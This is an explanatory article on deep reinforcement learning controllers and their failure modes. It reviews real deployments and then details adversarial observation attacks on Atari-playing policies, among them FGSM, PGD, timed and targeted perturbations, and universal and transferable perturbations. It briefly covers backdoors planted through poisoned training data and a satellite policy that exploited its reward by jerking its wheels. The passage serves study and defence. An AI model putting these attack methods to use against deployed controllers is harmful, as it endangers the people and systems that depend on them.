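# Safety and Vulnerabilities of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Complex Control

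## How deep reinforcement learning controls a system, and where it can fail

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Deep learning supplies the neural network, a large adjustable function that accepts raw input, such as camera images or motor readings, without an engineer first deciding which features matter. Researchers have used the combination to play video games and Go, fly racing drones, turn a satellite and shape the plasma in a fusion device. It also has its own kinds of failure, only some of which require an attacker. Most of them result from how the training works.

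### The control loop

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, learned to walk forward without a simulator. The learning program is the agent. Everything it acts on is the environment, including the floor and the robot's own legs. At each step the agent receives an observation, which consists of the motor angles, the body's tilt and how fast the body is turning. It then chooses an action, which here sets how far each leg swings and extends. The robot moves, the environment enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which Haarnoja and colleagues made larger for faster forward motion and smaller for jerky motion. This loop repeats for up to 500 steps, and one such run is called an episode.

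The state is the true situation of the environment, while the observation is only what the sensors report. Minitaur, for example, had no sensor for the grip of the floor under each foot. The researchers left the direction the robot faced out of the observation because that reading drifts. They also gave the agent the current and the past five observations and actions together, because delays in the machinery and contacts with the ground make a single reading a poor guide to what happens next.

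The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, write it as six items: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the number of steps H. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns a state, or in practice an observation, into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

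$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The sum, called the return, adds up the rewards of an episode, giving later ones less weight. 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in the starting position, the policy's choices and the environment's response. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead consequences matter. A reward a hundred steps away counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.99, but less than a ten-thousandth as much when γ = 0.9. At the lower value, a fall a hundred steps ahead has almost no influence on what the robot learns to do now.

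A value function estimates the return to be expected from a given point. The version that recurs most often is the Q-value, Q(s, a): the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best possible Q-values, written Q\*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An agent with the correct Q\* would need no planning, because it could just pick the action with the highest value.

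### Why a network replaces the table

For a small problem, a table of Q-values is enough. If a robot has four possible moves on a five-by-five grid, the table has 25 × 4 = 100 entries. The program sets them all to zero, lets the robot wander, and after each move replaces the entry just used with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the robot visits every square often enough, the table settles on the correct values. A person can then read the table and see what the robot will do anywhere on the grid.

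The table becomes impractical if the grid is replaced with a video game screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) shrank each screen to a grey image of 84 × 84 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. A game can show only a small fraction of these, but that is still far too many to visit one by one. The table also stores each entry separately, so what is learned on one screen doesn't carry over to a screen that differs by a single pixel.

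Mnih and colleagues therefore trained a network to compute the Q-values. It took the last four images as input, passed them through two layers of filters that detect local patterns and one layer of 256 units, and output one Q-value for each action the game allowed (4 to 18, depending on the game). Such a network has roughly 680,000 adjustable weights, which determine the values for every possible screen. Changing the weights to correct the value of one screen therefore changes the values of all the others. This lets the agent apply its experience to screens it has never seen, but it also means that nobody sets or checks the values for most screens.

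### Three ways to train the network

Mnih and colleagues' method is the deep Q-network (DQN). During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The program stores every step (what the agent saw, what it did, the reward, and what it saw next) in a replay memory. It then repeatedly draws 32 stored steps at random, computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current estimate. Drawing steps at random breaks up runs of nearly identical frames. It also dampens a feedback loop in which an agent that currently favours moving left collects new data mostly from the left of the screen, which can cause learning to get stuck or diverge. The 2015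 version added a target network, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a frozen copy of the weights, updated only periodically so that the target does not move with every correction. Because DQN needs a separate output for every action, it is better suited to discrete controls, such as a joystick, than to continuous ones, such as a leg that can swing to any angle.

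Policy-gradient methods skip the comparison of Q-values and adjust the policy directly. The most common is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. For a robot, the network's output is the centre of a bell curve over possible joint commands, and the agent samples from that curve. After a batch of steps the program estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better things went than a separately learned value function had predicted. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others. The danger is an overlarge step, after which the policy is ruined and collects useless data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes the average of

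$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

so that moving a probability more than 20% in the favourable direction earns nothing further within that batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, this limit gave an average of 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, dragged down by one task on which the training left the robot far worse than random. PPO's main cost is data: each round of updates needs fresh experience from the current policy, which is cheap in a simulator and expensive on a real robot.

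Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues used on the Minitaur, combines features of both. Like PPO in its usual form, it trains an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates values used to steer the actor towards better actions. Like DQN, it reuses old experience from a replay memory, but it handles continuous actions. SAC adds a bonus for randomness, αH, to each reward, where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and α sets the weight of the bonus. This keeps the agent exploring. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a policy that maximizes an imperfect estimate tends to favour actions whose value is overestimated. The Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 steps, about two hours of real time. Although it had trained only on flat ground, it then walked on a slope, pushed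 through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. The researchers credit this to the randomness in training.

### From games to working machines

Deep reinforcement learning became famous in February 2015 for its results on Atari games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half of them. Although the design was general, a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined trained networks with a search through possible moves, later defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its successor AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. All of these results were achieved in software. Unlike a Go program, which trains on exactly the game it will later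 play, a physical machine cannot train in exactly the conditions it will later face.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in a simulator and ran it unchanged on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then the policy, a small neural network, set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In the basic test, it kept the plasma's outline within 0.75 cm of the target on average. The researchers had considered 2 cm reasonable.

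Deep reinforcement learning has also beaten human champions at drone racing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), a drone called Swift raced three human champions on a real indoor track and won 15 of 25 races. The researchers trained its policy in simulation, but they recorded real flights and used the errors they found to correct the simulator, because a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator flies poorly. They controlled both the track and the hardware. In April 2025, a drone from TU Delft beat three former world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers had designed the track and the hardware instead. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and Blaha, 2026) describes the system, which flew at up to 100 km/h with a single camera and a network that commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second. A competition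 is harder for researchers to control than a laboratory trial, but it still has a fixed course.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) uploaded a policy network trained only in simulation to InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite already in orbit, and in December 2025 it controlled the satellite's orientation. In a series of seven turns, it settled within one degree of the target on every axis each time. The satellite's ordinary controller did so in three of seven, but its engineers had never tuned it for high precision, so the comparison favors the network. The tests lasted at most 15 minutes each, and the ordinary controller remained the default. The other flight demonstration that Lu and colleagues found involved Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Its first attempt to redock triggered a safety recovery, and the second succeeded after an operator started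 it.

Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for space missions in November 2026. Three reported tests in orbit, covering only two flights, and 131 fell into a category made up mainly of simplified or unspecified simulation. On the ground, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) finds that researchers who train directly on real robots still mostly test on robot arms at a tabletop. Everyday uses are less dramatic. For instance, operators have used deep reinforcement learning to cut the energy consumption of data centres, where a poor decision is unlikely to cause a collision.

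### What the network changes for safety

InnoCube's ordinary controller uses a formula with a few gains to correct the pointing error in proportion to its size and oppose the rotation in proportion to its speed. An engineer can use the formula to work out what the satellite will do at an angle no one has tried. A trained network also gives an output for every input, but the only way to find that output is to run the network, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Djebko and colleagues warn that networks tend to do well between the situations they trained on and badly beyond them. For example, Swift's vision system can fail if the lighting changes how the track looks.

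The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's physics and noise during training so that real conditions fall within the range. Djebko and colleagues varied the InnoCube satellite's moments of inertia, its resistance to being turned, by 15% either way. Domain randomization sometimes also helps a policy handle problems its designers didn't anticipate. InnoCube's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it, sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up. Nobody had modelled this delay, but the policy still brought the satellite to its target once the wheels responded. Networks often cope with unfamiliar conditions, but the worry is that nobody can say beforehand which conditions will make them fail.

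A second difficulty is that a controller's actions determine what it observes next. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label, but a robot that misplaces a foot has to choose its next action with its body tilted. If tilted bodies were rare in training, that action is likely to be worse too, and the errors compound. Kaufmann and colleagues never trained Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works. Djebko and colleagues guarded against runaway behavior with a separate program, the Safety Cage, which compared the satellite's readings with fixed limits and would switch the network off if a reading crossed one. This is a good fallback for InnoCube because its solar panels keep it charged even while it tumbles, but a walking robot would fall over if its controller were switched off mid-stride.

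Most algorithms need millions of steps, and early exploration on a real robot brings collisions and falls, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) notes. The Minitaur's two hours of training were unusually short. Engineers therefore train policies in simulation, but the policies also learn the simulator's errors. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAC's performance dropped when it was moved from simulator to robot. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some plasma conditions badly, so they ended any training run that reached those conditions, and the policy learned to avoid them. This method requires designers to know where their simulator is wrong.

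Finally, designers must get the reward right, which they rarely do at the first attempt. Haarnoja and colleagues had to penalize the Minitaur for pitching too far and for stretching its front legs under its body, because these were the most common failures that forced someone to reset it by hand. Djebko and colleagues added a penalty on fast rotation, then needed another on abrupt changes of command to stop the policy from exploiting the first by jerking the wheels back and forth. Even for Atari games, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 instead of using the true score. This kept learning stable across games, but they noted that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large gain from a small one.

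### Four places where control goes wrong

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. A slightly different division is more useful for tracing a failure to its cause, because it also covers unintentional failures. It groups failures by whether they arise in the observations, through other agents, during training, or in the reward.

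The control loop starts with observations. If someone alters the Minitaur's tilt reading by a fraction of a degree, the policy may shift weight onto the wrong foot because it acts on the reading, even though the floor, the legs and the true tilt have not changed. A change chosen to mislead the policy is called an adversarial perturbation. Changes to the screen too small to matter to a person have misled policies trained to play Atari games in the same way. Worn or noisy sensors can do similar harm by accident, though random errors are seldom the worst possible ones.

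Other agents can make a policy fail without tampering with its sensors. If a second robot steps into the Minitaur's path, the Minitaur's observations are still accurate, but its policy handles the situation badly. An attacker can train an agent to find such situations, producing an adversarial policy, and otherwise weak opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs this way. Even an agent that wasn't trained to attack can cause failures when the policy has no information about it. Swift's policy had none about its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from colliding with the other drone.

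Training is vulnerable because corrupted data can have a lasting effect on the network's weights. Someone who can tamper with the experience or rewards used in training can implant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a robot with a backdoor could walk normally in every test but fall when the trigger appears.

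When the reward is misspecified, a policy can earn a high return by doing something its designer did not want. This can happen even when the sensors work, the training data is clean, and there is no opponent. The failure is hard to detect from within the training process because the algorithm measures only the return, which is high.

### Threat models

Calling an agent "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust against. When there is an attacker, this specification is called the threat model, and it covers what the attacker knows, what it can change and what it is trying to achieve. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the person or trained network attacking it is called the adversary.

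Attacks differ first in what the adversary knows about the victim network. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the network's weights and can calculate exactly how a small change to each sensor reading would move each leg. In a black-box attack, it doesn't have the weights, but it may still be able to watch the victim act, try inputs and record the responses, or build an attack on a similar network of its own and hope that the victim has the same weakness.

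What the adversary can change also needs a limit, or the question becomes trivial, since anyone who can rewrite the whole screen can make an Atari player lose. For observations the limit is the perturbation budget ε. If o is the true observation and õ the altered one, the attack must satisfy

$$\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The bars denote a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Two experiments that use the same ε under different norms test different sets of changes. For example, take an 84 × 84 image with brightness running from 0 to 1. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 0.01 lets the adversary shift every pixel by 0.01. That same change has a Euclidean size of 0.84, because there are 7,056 pixels and the square root of 7,056 is 84. But a Euclidean budget of 0.84 would also let the adversary turn one pixel from black almost to white and leave the rest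 unchanged.

An adversary's goal may also vary, from minimising the agent's return to causing a particular wrong action or a fall at a chosen moment. Attacks can occur during training or after deployment, and access to the training data is a very different requirement from access to a camera. White-box tests are harder for a defence to pass than black-box tests. A defence that passes only black-box tests may work only because the attacker lacks knowledge of the model, and it could fail once someone copies the weights.

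## Atari players misled by tiny changes to the screen

Researchers first found adversarial perturbations in image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a change too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a picture, and that different networks often failed on the same altered picture. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed how to compute such changes in a single step (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*).

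It wasn't obvious that game-playing policies would have the same weakness as image classifiers. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own experience, so two agents trained on the same game can end up with quite different networks. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran the founding experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) using DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO is the forerunner of PPO and limits each update in a similar way. A3C plays many copies of the game at once and trains an actor and a critic on the combined experience.

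For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of the best. They froze the weights and let an adversary alter the network's input at every step. Each reported score is an average over ten rollouts, or complete runs of the game.

### The fast gradient sign method

The attack is easiest to derive for a linear function. Suppose an agent chooses between moving up and moving down, and the gap between the scores of the two actions is

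$$g(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where each x is the brightness of one pixel and each w is a fixed weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the gap by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If the adversary can change each pixel by at most ε, each product is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w), and it shifts the gap by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Reversing every sign shifts the gap equally far the other way.

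The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The Atari networks take four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the gap shifts by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28. Each pixel contributes only 0.00001 on average, but all the contributions push in the same direction. The agent's choice flips wherever the original gap was smaller than 0.28.

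With random noise, most of the contributions cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the typical shift is only about 0.0017, which is 168 times smaller than if all the contributions pushed in the same direction. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that random noise of up to 0.02 barely affected their A3C agent on Pong, whereas calculated perturbations of 0.001 ruined its play.

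A real policy network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given input. The weights of that function are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, the calculation that training already relies on, produces the whole gradient in one pass. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

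$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and J is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from a label y. For a picture of a cat, y is "cat", and increasing J pushes the output away from that label.

A game has no such label, because nobody has marked the correct move for each screen. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent plays well, so they used the agent's highest-rated action, a\*, as the label. The loss is −log π(a\* | x), and increasing it makes a\* less likely. The adversary doesn't choose which action replaces a\*.

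DQN needs one more adjustment. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a\* has probability 1 and everything else has probability 0. A very small change to the screen almost never alters those probabilities, which means the gradient is zero and gives the adversary no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into graded probabilities with the softmax function:

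$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

For example, two actions with Q-values of 2.0 and 1.8 get probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, which do shift with small changes. The adversary uses these probabilities only to calculate the perturbation, and the agent chooses actions as before.

### Many faint changes or a few strong ones

Huang and colleagues tested perturbations under three norms. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), FGSM changes every input by ε. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), it changes each input in proportion to its gradient. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the best attack under it puts the entire allowed change into the few inputs with the steepest gradients, making each as dark or as bright as possible.

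To make the attacks comparable, the researchers set the budget for each norm to the amount needed to change every input by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the budget is 0.168 under ℓ2 and 28.2 under ℓ1. The ℓ1 budget is enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. Against a DQN agent playing Pong, the ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one. The agent had been about to make a good move, but with the extra ball in its input, it missed the real ball and lost the point.

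For a given ε, the ℓ1 attacks lowered scores the most, partly because their budget is less restrictive. It allows every perturbation that fits within the ℓ∞ limit, and most of the perturbations it allows, such as the fake ball, exceed that limit. The ℓ1 attacks are also the easiest for a person to notice.

### What the attack did, and what it required

In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained with each of the three algorithms were vulnerable in every game, but the DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, though not in Pong. They suggested that stronger players may be more robust, since A3C generally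 scores higher on Atari. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, so playing strength may not be the reason.

A change of 0.001 is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store, because its 256 brightness levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A pixel at level 100 has the value 0.3922. Adding 0.001 gives 0.3932, which is closer to level 100 than to level 101, so rounding restores the original pixel. Huang and colleagues pointed out that their altered images become indistinguishable from the originals when converted to 8 bits.

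This makes the result more striking, because the network reacts to differences that its source images can't contain. It also makes the attack harder to carry out. Rounding would remove a change of 0.001 made to the screen or to an object in front of a camera, so an adversary has to alter the numbers after rounding, inside the software that passes them to the network. Someone with that much access could often do more harm by other means. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car in a similar way, but they tested only games. Perturbations larger than about 0.002 can survive rounding, and most later experiments allowed perturbations above that size.

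### Attacking a policy without its weights

Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, in which the adversary trained its own agent on the same game, made perturbations to mislead that agent, and applied them to the victim. These attacks work only if the perturbations transfer, meaning they also mislead a network they were not made for.

In the easier version, the adversary knew the victim's architecture and training algorithm but not its random starting weights. In the harder version, it computed perturbations using an agent trained with a different algorithm. The attacks weakened as the adversary knew less, but perturbations from a different algorithm still lowered scores substantially in most games, particularly when they were allowed to be larger. The ℓ1 attacks worked almost as well after transfer for most combinations of game and algorithm, probably because any network that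 has learned to follow the ball can be misled by a second ball.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that perturbations transfer between classifiers because networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear function. Whatever the cause, keeping the weights secret gives limited protection if an adversary can get a copy of the game. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a substitute policy and use it to prepare attacks on a victim whose weights they can't see.

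Transfer is less dependable outside games. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) covers robot policies that learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by maximizing rewards. On a simple lifting task, perturbations made for one algorithm did little harm to policies trained with another. On harder tasks they usually did more harm than random noise, although two of the algorithms remained fairly resistant.

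*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack built from recordings of a controller at work. In simulated robot tasks, recordings of a different controller caused about as much unsafe behaviour as recordings of the controller under attack, with a median ratio of 1.03. This is limited evidence that the attack transfers well, because even with the target controller's own recordings, it did more harm than comparable random perturbations in only 19 of 33 cases.

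### Repeating the gradient step

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, recalculating the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest image within the budget, which under ℓ∞ means limiting each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.004, and its gradient keeps the same sign, the first two steps move it to 0.504 and then 0.508. The third would move it to 0.512, so the projection sets it to 0.510. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value changes direction, which cannot happen in FGSM.

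In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies only on gradients. They ran it on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but the losses for a given image were nearly the same. This is good evidence that a much better perturbation is hard to find with gradients, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

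There is also evidence that networks are less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. Many networks are made of many linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. FGSM still works well in practice, but that doesn't show that the linear explanation is correct.

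### Choosing the moment and the destination

Huang and colleagues attacked at every step, although many steps in a game hardly matter. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle but can lose the point when the ball is close. Lin and colleagues used the policy itself to find the decisive moments. They measured the difference between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions:

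$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

A small value means the policy rates all actions about equally, so the choice probably matters little. A large value means the policy strongly favours one action over another. The adversary attacks only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. For DQN, Lin and colleagues first applied the softmax to the Q-values.

They also pushed the agent towards its least preferred action, rather than simply away from its best one. They used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small perturbation that produces a particular output, and stopped the search once the perturbation was below 0.007 under ℓ∞, or just under two brightness levels. On average across five games, attacking a quarter of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

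Kos and Song instead used the value function to time their attacks, perturbing a frame only when the agent's estimated return was high, as it is just before it scores. This took about 120 perturbations per game of Pong and was very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 and was much less effective.

Lin and colleagues' second tactic, the enchanting attack, steers the agent to a state the adversary has chosen. They trained a separate network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. During the attack, a planning program samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target and samples new sequences similar to those. The adversary then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The adversary plans again after each move, in case the agent took a different action.

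The researchers counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target screen. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. These success rates don't measure how easily an adversary could cause a disaster, because the researchers generated each target by playing random actions from the starting point. Every target was therefore reachable, but few were states an adversary would especially want.

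An attacker that forces a mistake at every step doesn't always do the most harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid on which the agent must move right from a certain square to reach the worst square, and would normally move right there anyway. An attacker that always forces a different action steers the agent away from the worst outcome, so stronger attackers plan over the whole episode.

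### Perturbations prepared in advance

An adversary who calculates a new perturbation for each frame must finish before the next frame arrives. At 60 frames a second, that leaves about 16 milliseconds after subtracting the agent's response time. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that FGSM was fast enough, at 1.3 milliseconds for a DQN agent playing Pong, but that it required write access to the agent's memory. The agent's input combines four frames, and FGSM alters all four, even though three are already in memory when the newest one arrives. An adversary who could rewrite that memory could simply replace the frames and wouldn't need a subtle perturbation.

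Kos and Song had already found that calculating a perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between did as much damage as calculating a new one for every frame. Perhaps, then, a single perturbation can work on all frames. Researchers call a perturbation that works on nearly any input a universal adversarial perturbation.

Tekgul and colleagues prepared their perturbation from a recording of one episode. They kept only the states where the agent's choice mattered, using a measure similar to Lin and colleagues'. Their program started with no perturbation and went through the states one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the agent's action, the program added the smallest change that did and cut the total back to the allowed size. It repeated this until the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the states or the program reached a set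 number of rounds. One version used a separate pattern for each of the four frames, and the other used one pattern for all of them.

Preparing the attack on the DQN agent for Pong took 36 seconds with separate patterns and 138 seconds with a shared one. Adding a pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. At ε = 0.01, the version with separate patterns lowered the agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, the worst possible result, and reduced another DQN agent's Freeway score from 34 to about 2. Of the DQN, PPO and A3C-related agents tested on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, only the PPO agent on Freeway avoided a complete collapse at this ε. Unlike FGSM perturbations at ε = 0.001, these are large enough to survive rounding. The adversary still needs the victim's weights to prepare the patterns, but not during the game.

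The same idea can give an adversary more control. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes CopyCAT, a method that prepares one pattern for each action. During play, the adversary picks an action and adds the matching pattern to make the agent take it. Prepared patterns are faster to use than perturbations made for a particular frame, but generally weaker. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) extends the approach beyond games with an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every camera image a surgical robot's policy receives.

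### Harmful directions shared across games

A universal perturbation works across the frames of one game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) tested whether a perturbation from one game also works in another. The paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, treats a perturbation as a direction in the space of all possible images. Korkmaz calculated a direction from a single random frame and added it, at a fixed strength, to every frame of a different episode or a different game. The strength was low enough that random noise of the same Euclidean size had little effect.

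The table shows the harm to agents trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. A value of 0 means the score did not fall, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. Korkmaz calculated directions with the Carlini–Wagner method and an elastic-net method, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

| Game under attack | Direction from the same game (elastic-net) | Direction from another game (elastic-net) | Direction from another game (Carlini–Wagner) | Random noise |
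|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net method, a direction from another game was far more harmful than noise in all six games. In James Bond it was more harmful than a direction from the game itself. But with the Carlini–Wagner method, the effect disappeared in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot. In *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, Korkmaz (2026) describes the attack as completely black-box, because the adversary doesn't need to know the training algorithm, the network or even the game. The results support this well for Pong and Road Runner, but in half of the games the effect depends on the method.

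A linear policy shows how one direction can work on many frames. Suppose the policy gives each action a the score w_a · s and takes the action with the highest score. Adding εw_b to the input raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖², whatever is on the screen. With a large enough ε, the agent takes action b almost everywhere. Korkmaz's agents behaved somewhat like this. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed decisions went to one action, which left the player stuck where almost any other move would have freed it. In James Bond, the perturbation pushed the agent towards an action that kept it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Calculating a new elastic-net direction for every frame of James Bond scattered the agent's actions and did much less harm (0.10 against 0.61).

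Korkmaz argues that the shared directions come from the games, which contain patterns that help an agent choose actions but can be altered by tiny changes. The directions also harmed agents trained to resist perturbations, which fits this view. But the agents were all variants of DQN, so their similar networks and training could also be the cause. Testing very different agents on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

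### Agents with a longer memory

DQN chooses each action using only the last four frames. A newer agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of how its environment changes and acts on a running summary of everything it has seen, so the effect of a disturbance in a single frame tends to fade. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 on Pong with ε = 24/255, starting 200 steps into each episode. A fixed universal perturbation lowered the score only from 21 to 18.

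The paper's own attack lowered the score to 3. It first runs PGD on 600 frames to find perturbations that reduce the critic's estimate of the return, then extracts the 32 directions, out of 12,288 possible ones, that best summarise the results. During play, it adjusts only the strengths of those 32 directions and blends each frame's perturbation with the previous one. On a simulated walking task, this lowered the agent's score from 952 to 704. Running PGD separately on every frame, with all the pixels free to change, only lowered it to 832, probably because the perturbations kept changing and their effects did not build up in the agent's memory.

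The fixed perturbation did nearly as well as the new attack on the walking task, with a score of 731, so its failure on Pong doesn't show that memory protects agents in general. Wang and colleagues played only five episodes per result and tested no agent without a memory. Their budget was 94 times the one that often halved scores in 2017, but the image sizes and training differ too much to attribute the whole difference to DreamerV3.

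## Simulated walkers against an attacker that plans ahead

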